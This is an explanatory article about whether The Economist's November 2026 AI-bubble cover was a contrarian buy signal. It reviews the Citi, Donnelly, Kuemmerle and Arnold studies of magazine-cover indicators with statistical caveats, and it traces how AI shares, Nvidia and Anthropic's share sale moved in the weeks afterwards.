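The hardest part to estimate is how frightened lenders and employers would become. Furman models a bust as roughly the boom in reverse, but faster, and warns that this is just one model. Chinn thinks the uncertainty from a disorderly fall in markets would itself reduce spending. Bloomberg accounts for some of this fear by including higher borrowing costs and weaker hiring. It still expects something closer to the end of the dotcom boom in 2000 than to the financial crisis of 2008, with more companies defaulting but no collapse of the financial system.

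## Why did some investors take the cover as a reason to buy?

Some investors took *The Economist*'s cover as a reason to buy AI shares because they think a magazine puts a market panic on its cover only when most of the frightened owners have already sold. The argument has some logic, but many owners still had shares to sell when the cover appeared in November 2026.

### Serious investors or people joking online?

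On 17 November the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網 reported that the cover had unexpectedly cheered investors. In its headline, the site asked whether the magazine had become the strongest "contrarian indicator", a sign of popular opinion that investors bet against. It also said there that investors were shouting that it was time to 抄底, or buy at the bottom.

In its list of the day's news, the site gave the article a shorter headline that had internet users cheering rather than investors. This suggests that much of the excitement was people joking online, and someone who posts that it's time to buy may not own any shares.

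At least one well-known professional, the American market strategist Ed Yardeni (2026), made the same argument under his own name. He wrote in *GLOBAL MARKETS CALL* on 15 November that the AI trade "should make a nice comeback" now that the magazine was predicting a crash. As evidence, he cited its 10 October cover, "Will bonds blow up?", which he thought had coincided with the peak in bond yields, the return that buyers of bonds receive, though he admitted that yields had risen again the week before. The ten-year US yield fell from about 5.3% on 6 October to near 5% on 23 November, so he was probably right about the direction, although six weeks is a short period to judge by.

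For Yardeni, the cover was extra support for a view of AI shares he already held. In an August headline he had asked whether AI had peaked, and his answer was "no". He became more cautious about the whole market in September, but by 24 October he was seeing opportunities to buy again, as he recalled in *Time To Sound The All Clear Signal?* (2026), published three days before the cover date.

Other readers took the warning at face value, not as a reason to buy. On 15 November the Taiwanese news site 臺灣郵報 published *《經濟學人》示警AI泡沫若破台灣衝擊恐更大* (2026), a fuller account of the magazine's argument. By that account, *The Economist* expected something like the end of the dotcom boom, with technology shares plunging, some companies failing and perhaps a mild recession. It thought a repeat of 2008 was less likely, partly because the largest technology companies still earn a lot of cash. The Taiwanese site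 warned that Taiwan could suffer more directly than the United States, through lower share prices, fewer orders for chips and servers, and weaker exports.

Other optimists cared about the magazine's arithmetic rather than its record, as in the Seeking Alpha analysis. *暴亏七位数仍在“抄底”* (周艾琳, 2026) describes an engineer at a large American technology company, identified as Terry, who had lost at least a million dollars on paper but still thought AI shares absurdly cheap. To support this view, which did not depend on the cover, he pointed out that customers rented new AI chips as soon as they came online and that rents had risen by more than 60% since May.

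Some investors did read the cover as a contrarian signal to buy, but there is little sign that this moved much money. Nobody appears to have counted how many bought because of it. If many did, other investors' selling outweighed their purchases, since the Nasdaq fell 10% in the following week. According to 周艾琳, hedge funds sold technology shares at their fastest pace in ten years over the eight weeks to early December.

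### Why gloom might be good for prices

Editors want covers that readers will recognise, so a market fall usually has to be in the news for weeks before it reaches the front page. Nervous owners sell during those weeks. According to the theory, few of them are left by the time the cover appears, so even modest buying can push prices up.

Say a company has 100 shareholders, and 30 of them are nervous enough to sell if the bad news continues. Ten sell in the first week, eight in the second, six in the third and four in the fourth. When the cover appears, only two nervous shareholders are left. If five buyers turn up that week, at least three of them will have to offer enough to tempt someone who wasn't planning to sell.

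Yardeni (2026) wrote in *Peak Fear?* in August that "too much pessimism tends to be bullish", meaning good for prices. His own forecasts show how this could work. He expected the companies in the S&P 500 to earn $425 per unit of the index in 2027. In September, as his list of worries grew, he cut his estimate of what investors would pay for the index from 19.8 times those profits to 18.6 times. That lowered his target for the index from about 8,400 to 7,900, although his profit forecast hadn't changed. If the worries passed and the multiple recovered, shares would gain about 6% with no increase in profits.

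By the same calculation, if AI spending fell and profits came in at $380, the index would be worth about 7,500 even at the higher multiple. A gloomy cover may be a sign that investors are paying a low multiple, but it can't show that the profits are safe. Pessimism is excessive only if the bad news turns out to be exaggerated, and a buyer needs to know that in advance.

三立新聞網 also reported a simpler argument from financial experts, that the market has already reacted to the news by the time a magazine is written, printed and on sale. This delay mattered more than usual in November because Nvidia's chief executive resigned at about the time the issue went to press.

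But although the delay is a reason not to sell in response to the cover, it isn't a reason to buy. Suppose bad news cuts a share from 100 to 80, and a magazine reports it two days later. If 80 is a fair price, the reader gains nothing by selling and can expect only an ordinary return from buying. The share is a bargain only if investors overreacted and it is worth more, say 90, and the delay isn't evidence that they did.

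### Had the frightened owners finished selling?

The cover came late for chip shares, which had lost about a fifth of their value before the election, but much less late for the rest of the market. At the end of election week the S&P 500 was only 6% below its high, so most people who owned AI shares through an index fund had lost little and had little reason to sell.

The idea that sellers run out is also incomplete, because every share sold has a buyer. In the example above, 28 nervous owners sold to 28 new ones. Some of the new owners may be patient, but others may have bought hoping for a quick rebound and will sell if it doesn't come. Owners who borrowed to buy may have to sell even if they are sure that prices will recover. The supply of sellers is therefore not fixed, and further bad news can increase it.

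Companies can also add to the supply by issuing new shares. Anthropic made the largest initial share sale in history in the week after the cover, and investors who wanted to buy into it may have sold other AI shares to raise the money. Lichtenberg (2026) reported on 18 November, in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*, that Owen Lamont of the fund manager Acadian saw the "smart money" getting out of stocks. Lamont had thought in January that AI was not yet a bubble, and his change of mind suggests that the sellers may not all have been frightened amateurs.

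If sellers were ever exhausted, it was probably on or after Friday 20 November, six days after the date on the cover. The Nasdaq fell 5% that day and the chip index more than 10%, according to 周艾琳. Data from the bank Goldman Sachs showed that investors' bets on AI shares, relative to their bets against them, had dropped to the lowest level in 26 months. Goldman thought short-term investors had given up. These figures measure what investors own, so they are better evidence about the remaining sellers than a magazine's choice of cover, though neither can show exactly when prices will turn.

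Bad news can also keep coming after the first of it is widely known. On 23 November CEPR's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (2026) called the plunge so far "a good beginning". The day before, *The Economist* had published another gloomy article, *How much more air can come out of the AI trade?* (2026), whose summary said that markets were troubled "for good reason". Investors who had treated the cover as a signal to buy could treat this article as another, at a lower price, but they could not know whether more would follow.

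Investors who buy too early can lose money even if they turn out to be right. 方 recalls that Warren Buffett, the American investor, recommended buying shares in October 2008, when the US market had already fallen by about 40%. The S&P 500 dropped another 20% to 30% before reaching its low in March 2009. Buffett could wait, and his advice worked out very well, but someone using borrowed money might have lost everything before the market recovered. In a letter to investors quoted by 周艾琳, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose hedge fund nearly collapsed in July, wrote of his own losses that being too early was the same as being wrong.

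The usual reassurance is that the market recovers in the end. 方 cites figures from the fund manager Capital Group showing that five years after each of the 18 largest falls since the Depression began, the S&P 500 was higher than at the start of the fall. That can't be right for the fall that began in March 2000, because the index was still more than 20% lower five years later. Capital Group probably counted from the bottom of each fall, which would make the figures much less useful to someone looking at a magazine cover, who doesn't know where the bottom is.

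Other contrarian signs have the same weakness. One compares Walmart's shares with those of luxury companies, on the theory that investors prefer a discount retailer when they expect hard times. 方 reports that Walmart's shares had done about 21% better since August, which some investors took to mean that fear had gone too far. But Walmart's shares also rose 18% during the 2008 financial crisis, when investors were right to be afraid.

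Even Kuemmerle, who trades on *The Economist*'s covers and was making money on its October bond cover, declined to buy this time. He wrote on 16 November that the AI cover failed his test because it concerned one industry rather than a whole market, and because the chip index was not yet at an extreme for the past year. In his experience, covers about crises in a single industry tend to appear in the middle of a fall, and buying after covers about banks had lost money all seven times.

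Yardeni (2026), in *US MARKETS CALL*, still called the fall a buying opportunity on 28 November, but now said it might become a bear market, usually defined as a drop of at least 20%. He expected any bear market to be short and shallow, like the one in 2022. The S&P 500 fell by about a quarter that year, so a similar fall could still have meant a large loss for someone who had bought on his first note.

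### The covers everyone remembers

Investors who distrust magazine covers usually mention "The Death of Equities", which the American magazine *BusinessWeek* ran in August 1979, and "Drowning in oil", which *The Economist* ran in March 1999. Two less famous *Economist* covers, on house prices in 2005 and on the financial crisis in 2008, should be considered alongside them.

| Cover | Price at the time | What happened next |
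|---|---|---|
| "The Death of Equities", August 1979 | S&P 500 at about 107 | about 102 three years later, about 345 after ten |
| "Drowning in oil", March 1999 | around $11 a barrel | about $25 by the end of the year |
| "After the fall", June 2005 | US house prices still rising | about a fifth lower by early 2012 |
| "World on the edge", October 2008 | S&P 500 at 1,099 | 677 after five months, 1,025 after a year |

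*BusinessWeek* argued that inflation was destroying the stock market and that at least 7 million shareholders had left it since 1970. This cover fits the theory about exhausted sellers better than any other famous one. But a reader who bought shares that week made no lasting profit for three years. The index rose by about 30% in 15 months and then lost the whole gain. By August 1982 consumer prices had risen by about a third, so even with dividends the buyer had lost money after inflation. The magazine was roughly right about those three years, though badly wrong about the decade that followed the cover. Shares took off only after the Federal Reserve had brought inflation under control and begun to cut interest rates.

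"Drowning in oil" was a much clearer mistake. *The Economist* suggested that oil might fall to $5 a barrel, and by December it had admitted its error under the headline "We woz wrong". The price more than doubled, partly because the oil producers' group OPEC agreed to pump less, less than three weeks after the cover, and not just because sellers had run out. Low prices had given OPEC's members a strong reason to cut production, which is a good argument for expecting very cheap commodities to recover. The argument applies less well to AI shares, because cloud companies can respond to falling prices by building fewer data centres, but that would cut the chipmakers' sales.

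On house prices the magazine was right. In June 2005 it called the worldwide rise the biggest bubble in history and told readers to prepare for the pain when it burst. American prices kept rising for about another year, then fell by more than a quarter. A contrarian who bought an American house because of the cover would have been ahead for a while and well behind by 2012. (The forecast did badly in Australia, where prices went on rising.)

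The October 2008 cover is the closest match to the AI cover because it also appeared after share prices had fallen a long way. The S&P 500 was then 30% below its peak, and it lost another 38% by March 2009.

Famous examples are poor evidence because people remember them for being wrong. Predictions that are right or only slightly wrong make less memorable stories. Suppose 100 covers make predictions about markets and half come true. Of the 50 failures, perhaps five are spectacular enough for investors to repeat for decades. Anyone judging by those five would think magazines were always wrong, although the 100 covers did as well as a coin toss. Kuemmerle found 137 *Economist* covers since 2000 that took a clear view of a market, and only a handful are part of the folklore.

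People can also choose the deadline for judging a forecast afterwards. "The Death of Equities" was a terrible forecast over ten years, but not over three. Such choices make it easy to call almost any gloomy cover a failure, because shares usually rise if the buyer waits long enough. Gloomy coverage has also sometimes come before a real collapse. Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, reported that the Cambridge and London Business School study of *The Economist*'s archive put the probability of a bubble at 94% before the dotcom crash.

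## How often have magazine covers been wrong about markets?

In the best-known studies, magazine covers were wrong about the market's direction over the following year about two times in three. This is partly because markets were rising, so buying after a gloomy cover would often have made money anyway. The research gives investors little reason to buy AI shares because of *The Economist*'s November 2026 cover.

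### Where the 68% comes from

Gregory Marks and Brent Donnelly, then analysts at the bank Citi, published the first of these studies in 2016. According to Grossman (2020), in *Got You Covered*, they went through nearly a thousand *Economist* covers, starting in 1998, and kept 44. Whaley (2020) lists their three conditions for keeping a cover: it had to refer clearly to a market theme or a type of asset, suggest an obvious opposite trade, and make a strong, unambiguous statement about direction.

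They then checked how the price of the related asset had moved. The hit rate for contrarians is the share of covers after which the price moved in the opposite direction to the one the cover suggested. It was 53.3% after 180 days, little better than a coin toss, and 68.2% after 360 days, or 30 covers out of 44. Goepfert (2016), in *King Dollar*, quotes these figures from *The Economist*'s own report on the study. Buying after gloomy covers gained an average of 18% over the next year, and betting on a fall after cheerful ones gained 7.5%.

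Donnelly updated the work in Advisor Perspectives' *The Magazine Cover Jinx* (2024), using covers of *The Economist* and *Time* since 1997. He counted 39 gloomy covers and 23 cheerful ones, excluding those about a single company's shares, and checked prices one, three, six, 12 and 24 months later. Betting against the covers was right about 65% of the time after a year. He concluded that someone who invested in the direction of an *Economist* cover should expect to lose roughly 10% in a year.

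The update adds less evidence than it seems to, because it draws mostly on the same magazine and years. If Donnelly kept all 44 of the original covers, only about 18 were new. A hit rate of 65% would give about 12 hits from 18 covers, and 55% would give about 10, so the new covers are too few to show which rate is right.

Since late 2021 Donnelly has also tracked these trades as they happen, in an imaginary fund he calls Magazine Cover Capital. This is a better test because he chooses each trade before he knows the result. He admitted in 2024 that *The Economist* had not been a great contrarian indicator recently.

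### How many hits would luck produce?

If each of the 44 covers had been a coin toss, the chance of 30 or more hits would be 1.1%. Statisticians usually also count the equally extreme result of 14 or fewer hits, which doubles the chance to a p-value of about 0.02. Researchers often treat a p-value below 0.05 as a sign that a result isn't due to luck alone.

A contrarian's success rate should be compared with the base rate, not with a coin toss. The base rate is how often the same move happens when there is no signal. Shares rise in most years, so a contrarian who bought after a gloomy cover would usually have made money even if the editors had chosen their covers at random.

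Assume that prices rise in 70% of all twelve-month periods. A purchase then has a 70% chance of paying off and a bet on a fall only 30%. If Citi's covers divided in the same proportions as Donnelly's later ones, about 28 were gloomy and 16 cheerful. The number of hits to expect without any skill is:

28 × 0.7 + 16 × 0.3 = 24.4, or 55% of 44

| Assumption | Hits expected from 44 covers | Chance of 30 or more |
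|---|---|---|
| Every cover is a coin toss | 22 | 1% |
| Prices rise in 60% of years, 28 gloomy covers and 16 cheerful | 23.2 | 3% |
| Prices rise in 70% of years, 28 gloomy covers and 16 cheerful | 24.4 | 5% |
| Prices rise in 70% of years, all 44 covers gloomy | 30.8 | 67% |

The 70% figure is meant for shares. Currencies and commodities don't tend to rise steadily as shares do, so 60% is probably fairer for a mixed list. At 60%, the two-sided p-value rises from about 0.02 to about 0.05. The result is still interesting, but the 68% alone makes it look much stronger than it is.

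The last row is useful to anyone deciding whether to buy shares after a gloomy cover. If shares rise in 70% of years anyway, a 68% chance of a gain after such a cover is about the same as usual.

The results for cheerful covers are harder to explain away, because bets on a fall usually lose money when markets are rising. Donnelly considers them his most striking result, since most of the assets he studied have risen greatly since 1997. *The Magazine Cover Indicator* (Chow, 2022) summarises what looks like an earlier version of Donnelly's update, in which bets against cheerful covers gained 9% on average after six months, 8% after a year and nothing after two years. But there were only about 20 cheerful covers, so a few large falls could have produced those averages.

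One large gain can also raise the average for gloomy covers. Oil rose about 127% in the nine months after the March 1999 cover, "Drowning in oil". If that cover was one of the 28 gloomy covers in the Citi study, it alone added about 4.5 percentage points to the average gain of 18%.

### Who decides what a cover predicted?

Careful researchers evidently disagree about which covers make a clear prediction. Marks and Donnelly rejected about 95% of the covers they looked at. Kuemmerle, who tested the signal again in November 2026, rejected about 90% of his. He found roughly five usable covers a year, while they found fewer than three, even though most of their period falls within his.

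People who compile lists of covers also know what happened next. Someone who remembers that oil more than doubled after March 1999 can't easily judge that cover's tone as a reader would have at the time. Even to an honest compiler, an ambiguous cover looks a bit clearer if the market later moved sharply against it, and so it gets onto the list. The usual remedy is to have several people grade the covers without knowing the dates or the later prices. Donnelly thinks other people's choices would change his results only slightly, and he published his full list so that they could check.

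If two of the Citi study's 30 hits had counted as misses, the p-value against a coin toss would have risen from 0.02 to almost 0.10.

Matching a cover to an asset is also difficult. *The Economist* complained that some of Citi's links were a stretch, according to a MoneyWeek article about the magazine's response. The magazine asked whether a cover opposing Scottish independence was really a pessimistic view of British shares. Grossman, who gives that cover's headline as "UK RIP?", agrees with the magazine that an economy and its stock market don't always move together.

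Donnelly had the same difficulty in 2024, when *The Economist* called the American economy "The envy of the world". A contrarian could have bet against American shares or the dollar. Donnelly chose to buy long-term US government bonds, which tend to gain when the economy weakens. Over the following year American shares rose by more than a tenth and the dollar fell by about 5%, so the cover was right if judged by shares and wrong if judged by the dollar.

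Whether a cover counts as wrong also depends on when it is judged. Three covers in 1999 warned about a bubble in technology shares, and the Nasdaq doubled between that September and its peak in March 2000. The index was still about a third above its September 1999 level after one year, which makes the covers wrong, but more than 40% below it after two, which makes them right.

Investors who collect examples informally can choose a different deadline for each one. Whaley counts "The new titans", a January 2018 cover about Facebook, Google and Amazon, as a success for the theory because all three companies' shares peaked seven trading days later. Amazon fell 15.6% in the next five days and then climbed to new records. He also cites an early 2020 cover on technology companies, after which technology shares lost 14%, but the pandemic was frightening investors in almost every industry at the time.

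### Why 44 covers are fewer than they look

The tests above count each cover as separate evidence, which overstates how much evidence there is. If two covers about the same market appear a month apart, the one-year periods used to judge them overlap by eleven months. The three 1999 covers could count as three successes for contrarians after one year, but a single rise in technology shares produced all three successes.

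If the 44 covers contained only as much information as 25 that didn't overlap, the same hit rate would mean 17 hits out of 25. The p-value against a coin toss would then be 0.11, before adjusting for rising markets.

A researcher would need about 190 independent covers to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true hit rate of 65% from a base rate of 55%. At the rate Marks and Donnelly found usable covers, collecting that many would take about 80 years.

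### What happened to companies on magazine covers

Arnold, Earl and North (2007), in *Are Cover Stories Effective Contrarian Indicators?*, dealt with the base rate directly by comparing each company's share price with the rest of the market. They looked at covers of *Business Week*, *Fortune* and *Forbes* between 1983 and 2002, and found 593 cover stories that each focused on one company. They had enough share price data for 549 of them.

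The researchers graded each headline from 1, for a very innovative or profitable company, to 5, for one doing very badly or caught in a scandal. Coverage in these magazines was much more favorable than in *The Economist*, with 350 positive stories and only 100 negative ones. The researchers measured returns for up to 500 trading days before and after publication, leaving out publication day so that an immediate reaction to the story wouldn't distort the results. If a company left the stock market, they counted its return up to that point, so that the averages still included companies that failed.

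The table gives average returns for 250 trading days, about a year. The very negative stories are also included among the negative ones.

| Tone of the cover | Year before | Compared with the market | Year after | Compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | +43.7% | +28.2 points | +18.2% | +5.9 points |
| Negative | −2.1% | −16.0 points | +13.2% | +3.6 points |
| Very negative | −6.3% | −20.4 points | +18.8% | +6.0 points |

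Companies' shares gained an average of 13.2% after negative covers, while the market gained 9.6% over the same periods. That 3.6-point difference could have been luck, since its margin of error runs from about −4 to +11 points. Arnold and colleagues found practically no difference from the market in a second test that gives less weight to a few big winners. When they compared each company with another of similar size in the same industry, the gap was 3.2 points, which could also have been luck. The study found no clear contrarian effect, though it can't rule out a useful one.

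Betting against companies with positive covers would have lost money, since their shares rose 18.2% on average.

The clearest pattern is that companies' extreme performance ended after they appeared on covers. Those with positive covers beat the market by 28 points in the year before and by only 6 in the year after, while those with negative covers stopped falling behind. Regression to the mean can explain this even if the magazines had no influence and investors didn't panic. A company gets onto a cover after an exceptional year, good or bad, and exceptional years are partly luck, so the next one is usually more ordinary.

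The study's practical advice was modest. An investor who was betting against a company should consider stopping once a negative cover appeared. InvestmentNews' *Magazine cover has a bull on it* reported this as evidence that company covers can be decent contrarian indicators. Closing a bet against a share is a long way from buying it, though, and Arnold and colleagues wrote that negative covers were not a good signal for contrarian trading. (The figures here come from their manuscript of June 2006. The journal later printed a correction to the published article in *Errata* (2007).)

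Gloomy coverage may be a better signal in other markets. *Media Sentiment and Currency Reversals* used software to analyse 1.2 million news articles about 48 exchange rates over 35 years. Buying the currencies with the gloomiest coverage and selling those with the most cheerful produced strong returns. Nobody had to pick the articles by hand, and the strategy doesn't need all the currencies to rise, because it buys some and sells others. This is good evidence that journalists can be too gloomy or too cheerful, but the articles were ordinary currency news rather than magazine covers, and Donnelly found currency covers less useful to contrarians than he had expected.

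### Can anyone trade on it?

A signal can be right more often than chance and still earn too little to be worth following. Kuemmerle tested whether trading against *The Economist*'s covers was worthwhile by reading all 1,373 from January 2000 to November 2026 and classing 137 as clear calls on an asset, a country or a theme. For each of the 137, he calculated the result of buying after gloom or betting on a fall after euphoria, using a fund or index that investors can easily trade. A new cover on the same theme replaced the old one.

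The trades gained an average of 2.7% over twelve months. By his own account, most of that came from trades based on gloomy covers about the broad stock market, which did well mainly because shares rise over time.

By a rough calculation, the covers may have added little to his return. Suppose 63% of his trades were purchases, as in Donnelly's sample, and every asset rose by 8.2% a year, the return on the share index he used. Someone trading at random in those proportions would have earned 63% of 8.2% minus 37% of 8.2%, or about 2.1%. His return was 2.7% before costs, so the covers would have added 0.6 of a percentage point. Many of his assets probably rose more slowly than American shares, in which case the covers added more, but with a total return that small, they can't have added much.

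Kuemmerle added the trades to an S&P 500 holding and kept each trade for three to twelve months. This lowered the annual return from 8.2% to 7.6%. Over 27 years, $10,000 would have grown to about $72,000 instead of $84,000.

Kuemmerle got better results by adding rules. He waits for a sign that the price has turned before he trades, sells automatically if the loss reaches a set limit, and takes some profit at set targets. This leaves about 1.2 trades a year, or roughly 32 over the whole period. If each trade risks 3% of the money, the strategy earns 2.3% a year after costs. Its Sharpe ratio, which compares the return with how much it varies, is a respectable 0.55. Because the trades have little connection with the stock market, he thinks they work best as a small addition to a portfolio of shares.

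But Kuemmerle tried 875 combinations of rules to get that result. If someone tested 875 unrelated rules that were all useless, about 44 would pass the usual 5% test by luck, and over 27 years the best of them would probably have a Sharpe ratio of around 0.6. His combinations were variations on one idea, so they amount to far fewer separate attempts, and the best Sharpe ratio from luck alone would probably have been lower than 0.6. He admits that the exact settings make the result look better than it should, but says the broad pattern is robust. Only new covers can test that claim, and this will be slow because the strategy makes just 1.2 trades a year.

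Kuemmerle also benefits if readers believe the improved version, because at the end of the same newsletter he invites institutional investors to put money into his strategy or copy it. In his favour, he published the disappointing version too, and he did not recommend a trade on the widely discussed AI cover. He is less reliable on earlier research. He writes that commodity covers were Donnelly's weakest signal, but Donnelly called *The Economist* "shockingly bad on commodity direction", which makes those covers a strong signal for anyone betting against the magazine.

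Donnelly found that betting against cheerful covers made money, but Kuemmerle, who used about twice as many covers in total, lost money doing so even with his extra rules. He found that buying made money only after panic about countries, interest rates or currencies, and only once prices had started to recover.

### Does the AI cover count as a signal?

Kuemmerle's rules rejected the AI cover because it concerned a single industry and the chip index was not at a 52-week high or low.

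The objection to single-industry covers rests mainly on his seven failed purchases after covers about banks. If each purchase had a 50% chance of success, the chance of seven failures in a row would be less than 1%. But anyone who sorts covers into many groups should expect one group to look extreme by luck. Bank covers also tend to cluster during a crisis, so the seven failures may reflect only one or two long falls. Even if the failures were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about a third. Banks are also different from AI companies, though both can suffer when lenders lose confidence. The bank covers are a fair reason to distrust the AI cover as a signal to buy, but they are far too little evidence to justify selling.

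The 52-week rule depends more on how far chip shares had risen than on how frightened investors were. By the end of election week the chip index was about 29% below its October peak, but it would have had to fall another 24% to return to its level at the end of 2025, which was within the past 52 weeks. The cover therefore failed this rule, but it could easily have passed one that measured panic by the fall from the peak.

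Donnelly might have left the cover out. He excludes covers whose direction is ambiguous, and "Whatever next?" doesn't indicate which way prices will go. Someone studying covers would normally ignore the headline inside. If he had included the cover, he would still have had to decide whether it was about the whole Nasdaq or only chipmakers. His rules would not have let him use Nvidia's shares.

The closest match in the work of Arnold and colleagues is the group of very negative stories, which includes stories about scandals and companies that might have to change their management. Those companies' shares rose 18.8% on average in the following year. They beat the market by 6 points, but luck could easily explain a gap of that size. A buyer therefore had good reason to expect roughly the market's return, but no firm basis for expecting more.

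Citi's contrarians had a hit rate about 13 percentage points above the 55% that rising markets alone would have produced. If the chance that AI shares would be higher in a year was 70% before the cover, adding all 13 points would raise it to 83%. That is far too much, because the 13 points come from a hand-picked list with overlapping periods, and the signal has done worse since. An increase of two or three points is easier to defend, and the record of bank covers is a reason to add nothing.

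## What happened to AI shares after the cover?

AI shares fell sharply in the week after the cover and then recovered part of the loss. By 4 December 2026 the Nasdaq Composite was 3.8% below its last close before the issue's date. That fall was far too small to count as a crash, but investors who had bought an index fund because of the cover were losing money.

The issue is dated Saturday 14 November, so the comparison starts on Friday, when the Nasdaq closed at 25,136, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops Friday on Nvidia Fallout But Ends the Week Up*. The magazine usually puts its leaders online on Thursday, and starting from that day's close would make the Nasdaq's losses almost one percentage point larger, because the index fell 0.9% on Friday.

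The later closes come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026) and *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The levels for 20 November and 3 December are calculated from the next day's change in points.

| Close | Nasdaq Composite | Since 13 November | S&P 500 | Since 13 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November | 25,136 | | 7,561 | |
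| 20 November | 22,617.73 | −10.0% | 6,910.39 | −8.6% |
| 23 November | 24,089.56 | −4.2% | 7,237.17 | −4.3% |
| 3 December | 24,773.02 | −1.4% | 7,405.98 | −2.1% |
| 4 December | 24,186.78 | −3.8% | 7,297.07 | −3.5% |

The Philadelphia chip index swung much more from day to day but ended at almost the same level. Based on percentages from Mawson and EconoTimes, it was at about 9,330 on 6 November, a week before the cover, and about 9,630 on 2 December, still 27% below its 6 October close.

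### The week to 20 November

When the cover appeared, the losses were mostly limited to AI companies' shares. Global chip shares were nearly 40% below their peak, but sectors outside AI had reached new highs, according to TMTPost's *全球芯片股较峰值回撤近四成，AI泡沫破了吗？* (2026). The Dow, at 52,347, was higher than it had been in early October.

Over the next five trading days the fall spread beyond the AI industry. The Dow lost 8%, and the Nasdaq had its steepest weekly drop since 2020. Croucher reported that companies listed on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion of market value. By Friday the index was 18% below its October record, close to a bear market. The spread of losses counts against the theory that the nervous owners had already sold by the time the cover came out, because many people who owned shares outside the AI industry had only just started to lose money.

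Nvidia's shares fell 23% over the week even though the company reported good results on Tuesday 17 November, with quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. One reason may be that the quarter ended on 25 October, before the first report about Huang and before the election. The results showed that demand had been strong until then, but investors were worried about what would happen next. However, the results also included a forecast of higher sales for the following quarter.

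Anthropic's shares began trading two days later. The company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, and Bloomberg reported that investors had asked for about six times as many as were on offer. It ended up selling 980 million at $83, according to Roberts, which raised about $81 billion and valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. (He also writes that the sale brought in over $200 billion, which can't be right at that price.)

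The shares rose as high as $117, then fell back almost to $83 within a day. Anyone who bought at the top lost nearly 30%. Investors were paying about 22 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue at $83 a share and about 31 times at $117.

If the magazine was predicting a crash in investment, the sale is evidence against that so far. During the Nasdaq's worst week for six years, an AI lab raised more money than it had first sought. But the next lab may find it harder to sell shares, because buyers have now seen how quickly the first day's gain can disappear.

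The worst day was Friday 20 November, which accounted for about half of the Nasdaq's loss for the week.

### The rebound of 23 November

Nvidia's shares closed 31.5% higher on the day Huang returned, their biggest daily rise since May 2003, according to The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Soars 1,471 Points as Huang Returns to Nvidia* reported that Nvidia's market value rose by $954 billion, a one-day record for any listed American company. The chip index gained 14%, and CoreWeave, a neocloud, rose 22.3%, from about $39.50 to just over $48.

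Published figures for Nvidia's gain that day range from 31% to 37%, mainly because some were recorded before the market closed. A photo caption published with The Economist's *Jensen Huang’s bail-out will not be the AI boom’s last* (2026) gives 37% as the day's high. Roberts's figure of 35% probably also dates from before the close. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026) gives 31.05%, recorded ten minutes after trading ended, and Xinhua gives 31.48%.

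A 37% rise only slightly more than reverses a 23% fall, because it starts from a lower price. A share that cost 100 before the week began would fall to 77 and then rise to about 105. With the closing gain of 31.48% instead, it would rise to about 101.

Nvidia's shares fell from about $163 before the cover to $125.50, then recovered to end the day at $165, a gain of roughly 1%. Someone who bought at the day's high had lost 4% by the close. Even after the rebound, the company was worth about 30% less than in early October.

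Other AI shares recovered less. The Nasdaq regained 58% of the points it had lost during the week. The chip index fell 10% on Friday and rose 14% on Monday, which left it 2.6% above its level before Friday's fall.

### The fall of 4 December

By 3 December the Nasdaq had climbed to within 1.4% of its level before the cover. The next day the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's fourth-quarter target.

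The companies that had gained most from Huang's return lost heavily. The figures for individual companies come from Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*.

| | 23 November | 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | +31.5% | −7.8% |
| CoreWeave | +22.3% | −12.2% |
| Oracle | +12.3% | −9.5% |
| Nasdaq Composite | +6.5% | −2.4% |

Shares in Oracle, which agreed a $300 billion data-centre deal with OpenAI last year, fell to their lowest price in more than three years, wiping out their whole gain from 23 November. CoreWeave's fall wiped out about two-thirds of a 22.3% rise.

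Nvidia had a separate problem. Senators had questioned Huang the day before about chips that may have reached China, and on Friday the news site Semafor reported that the company would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report. In its notice to the regulator, Nvidia admitted serious weaknesses in its internal controls, according to *AI狂潮裂縫* (蔡鎤銘, 2026). Senior executives had failed to declare relationships that could involve conflicts of interest, and staff had not passed some whistleblowers' complaints up to the right people. Nvidia said the weaknesses had caused no errors in its past accounts.

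Share prices don't show whether investors were reacting to this news or to the report about OpenAI, because Nvidia has guaranteed some of OpenAI's obligations. After that day's fall, Nvidia's shares could be above their pre-cover price only if they had gained more than 7% in the seven trading days since Huang's return.

Anthropic's shares rose 4.1% on the same day. Luke Lango, an investment newsletter editor quoted by Kiplinger, thought customers were probably moving between labs rather than giving up on AI. The rise may also be partly due to Nasdaq's announcement on 3 December that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100 on the 21st. Funds that track the index will have to buy Anthropic's shares regardless of the price.

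Choe (2026), in *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks*, reported that Friday's losses cancelled the week's gains, but Kiplinger reported that all three main indices rose for the week. According to 蔡鎤銘, the S&P 500 lost less than 0.1% over the week and the Nasdaq gained about 0.2%, so Kiplinger was probably wrong about the S&P 500. The Nasdaq-100 gained 0.6%, according to APA's *US-Börsen mit deutlichen Abschlägen vor dem Wochenende* (2026). A trader told APA that investors still lacked the conviction for a lasting recovery.

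### Why did prices fall when they did?

Commentators offered four main explanations for how AI shares moved in the week to 20 November: high interest rates, doubts about Anthropic's valuation, Huang's departure and the way the industry finances itself. Investors knew about all four during the same five days, so prices can't show how much each contributed, but the order of events makes some more convincing than others.

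Interest rates fit the timing worst. Before the week began, traders saw a 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates in December, so a rise would not have been much of a surprise. The US government's ten-year borrowing cost was also lower by 23 November than in early October, and on 4 December it fell while AI shares were falling. High rates help explain why investors would pay less for profits that are years away and why companies with large debts worried them, but not a 10% fall in one particular week.

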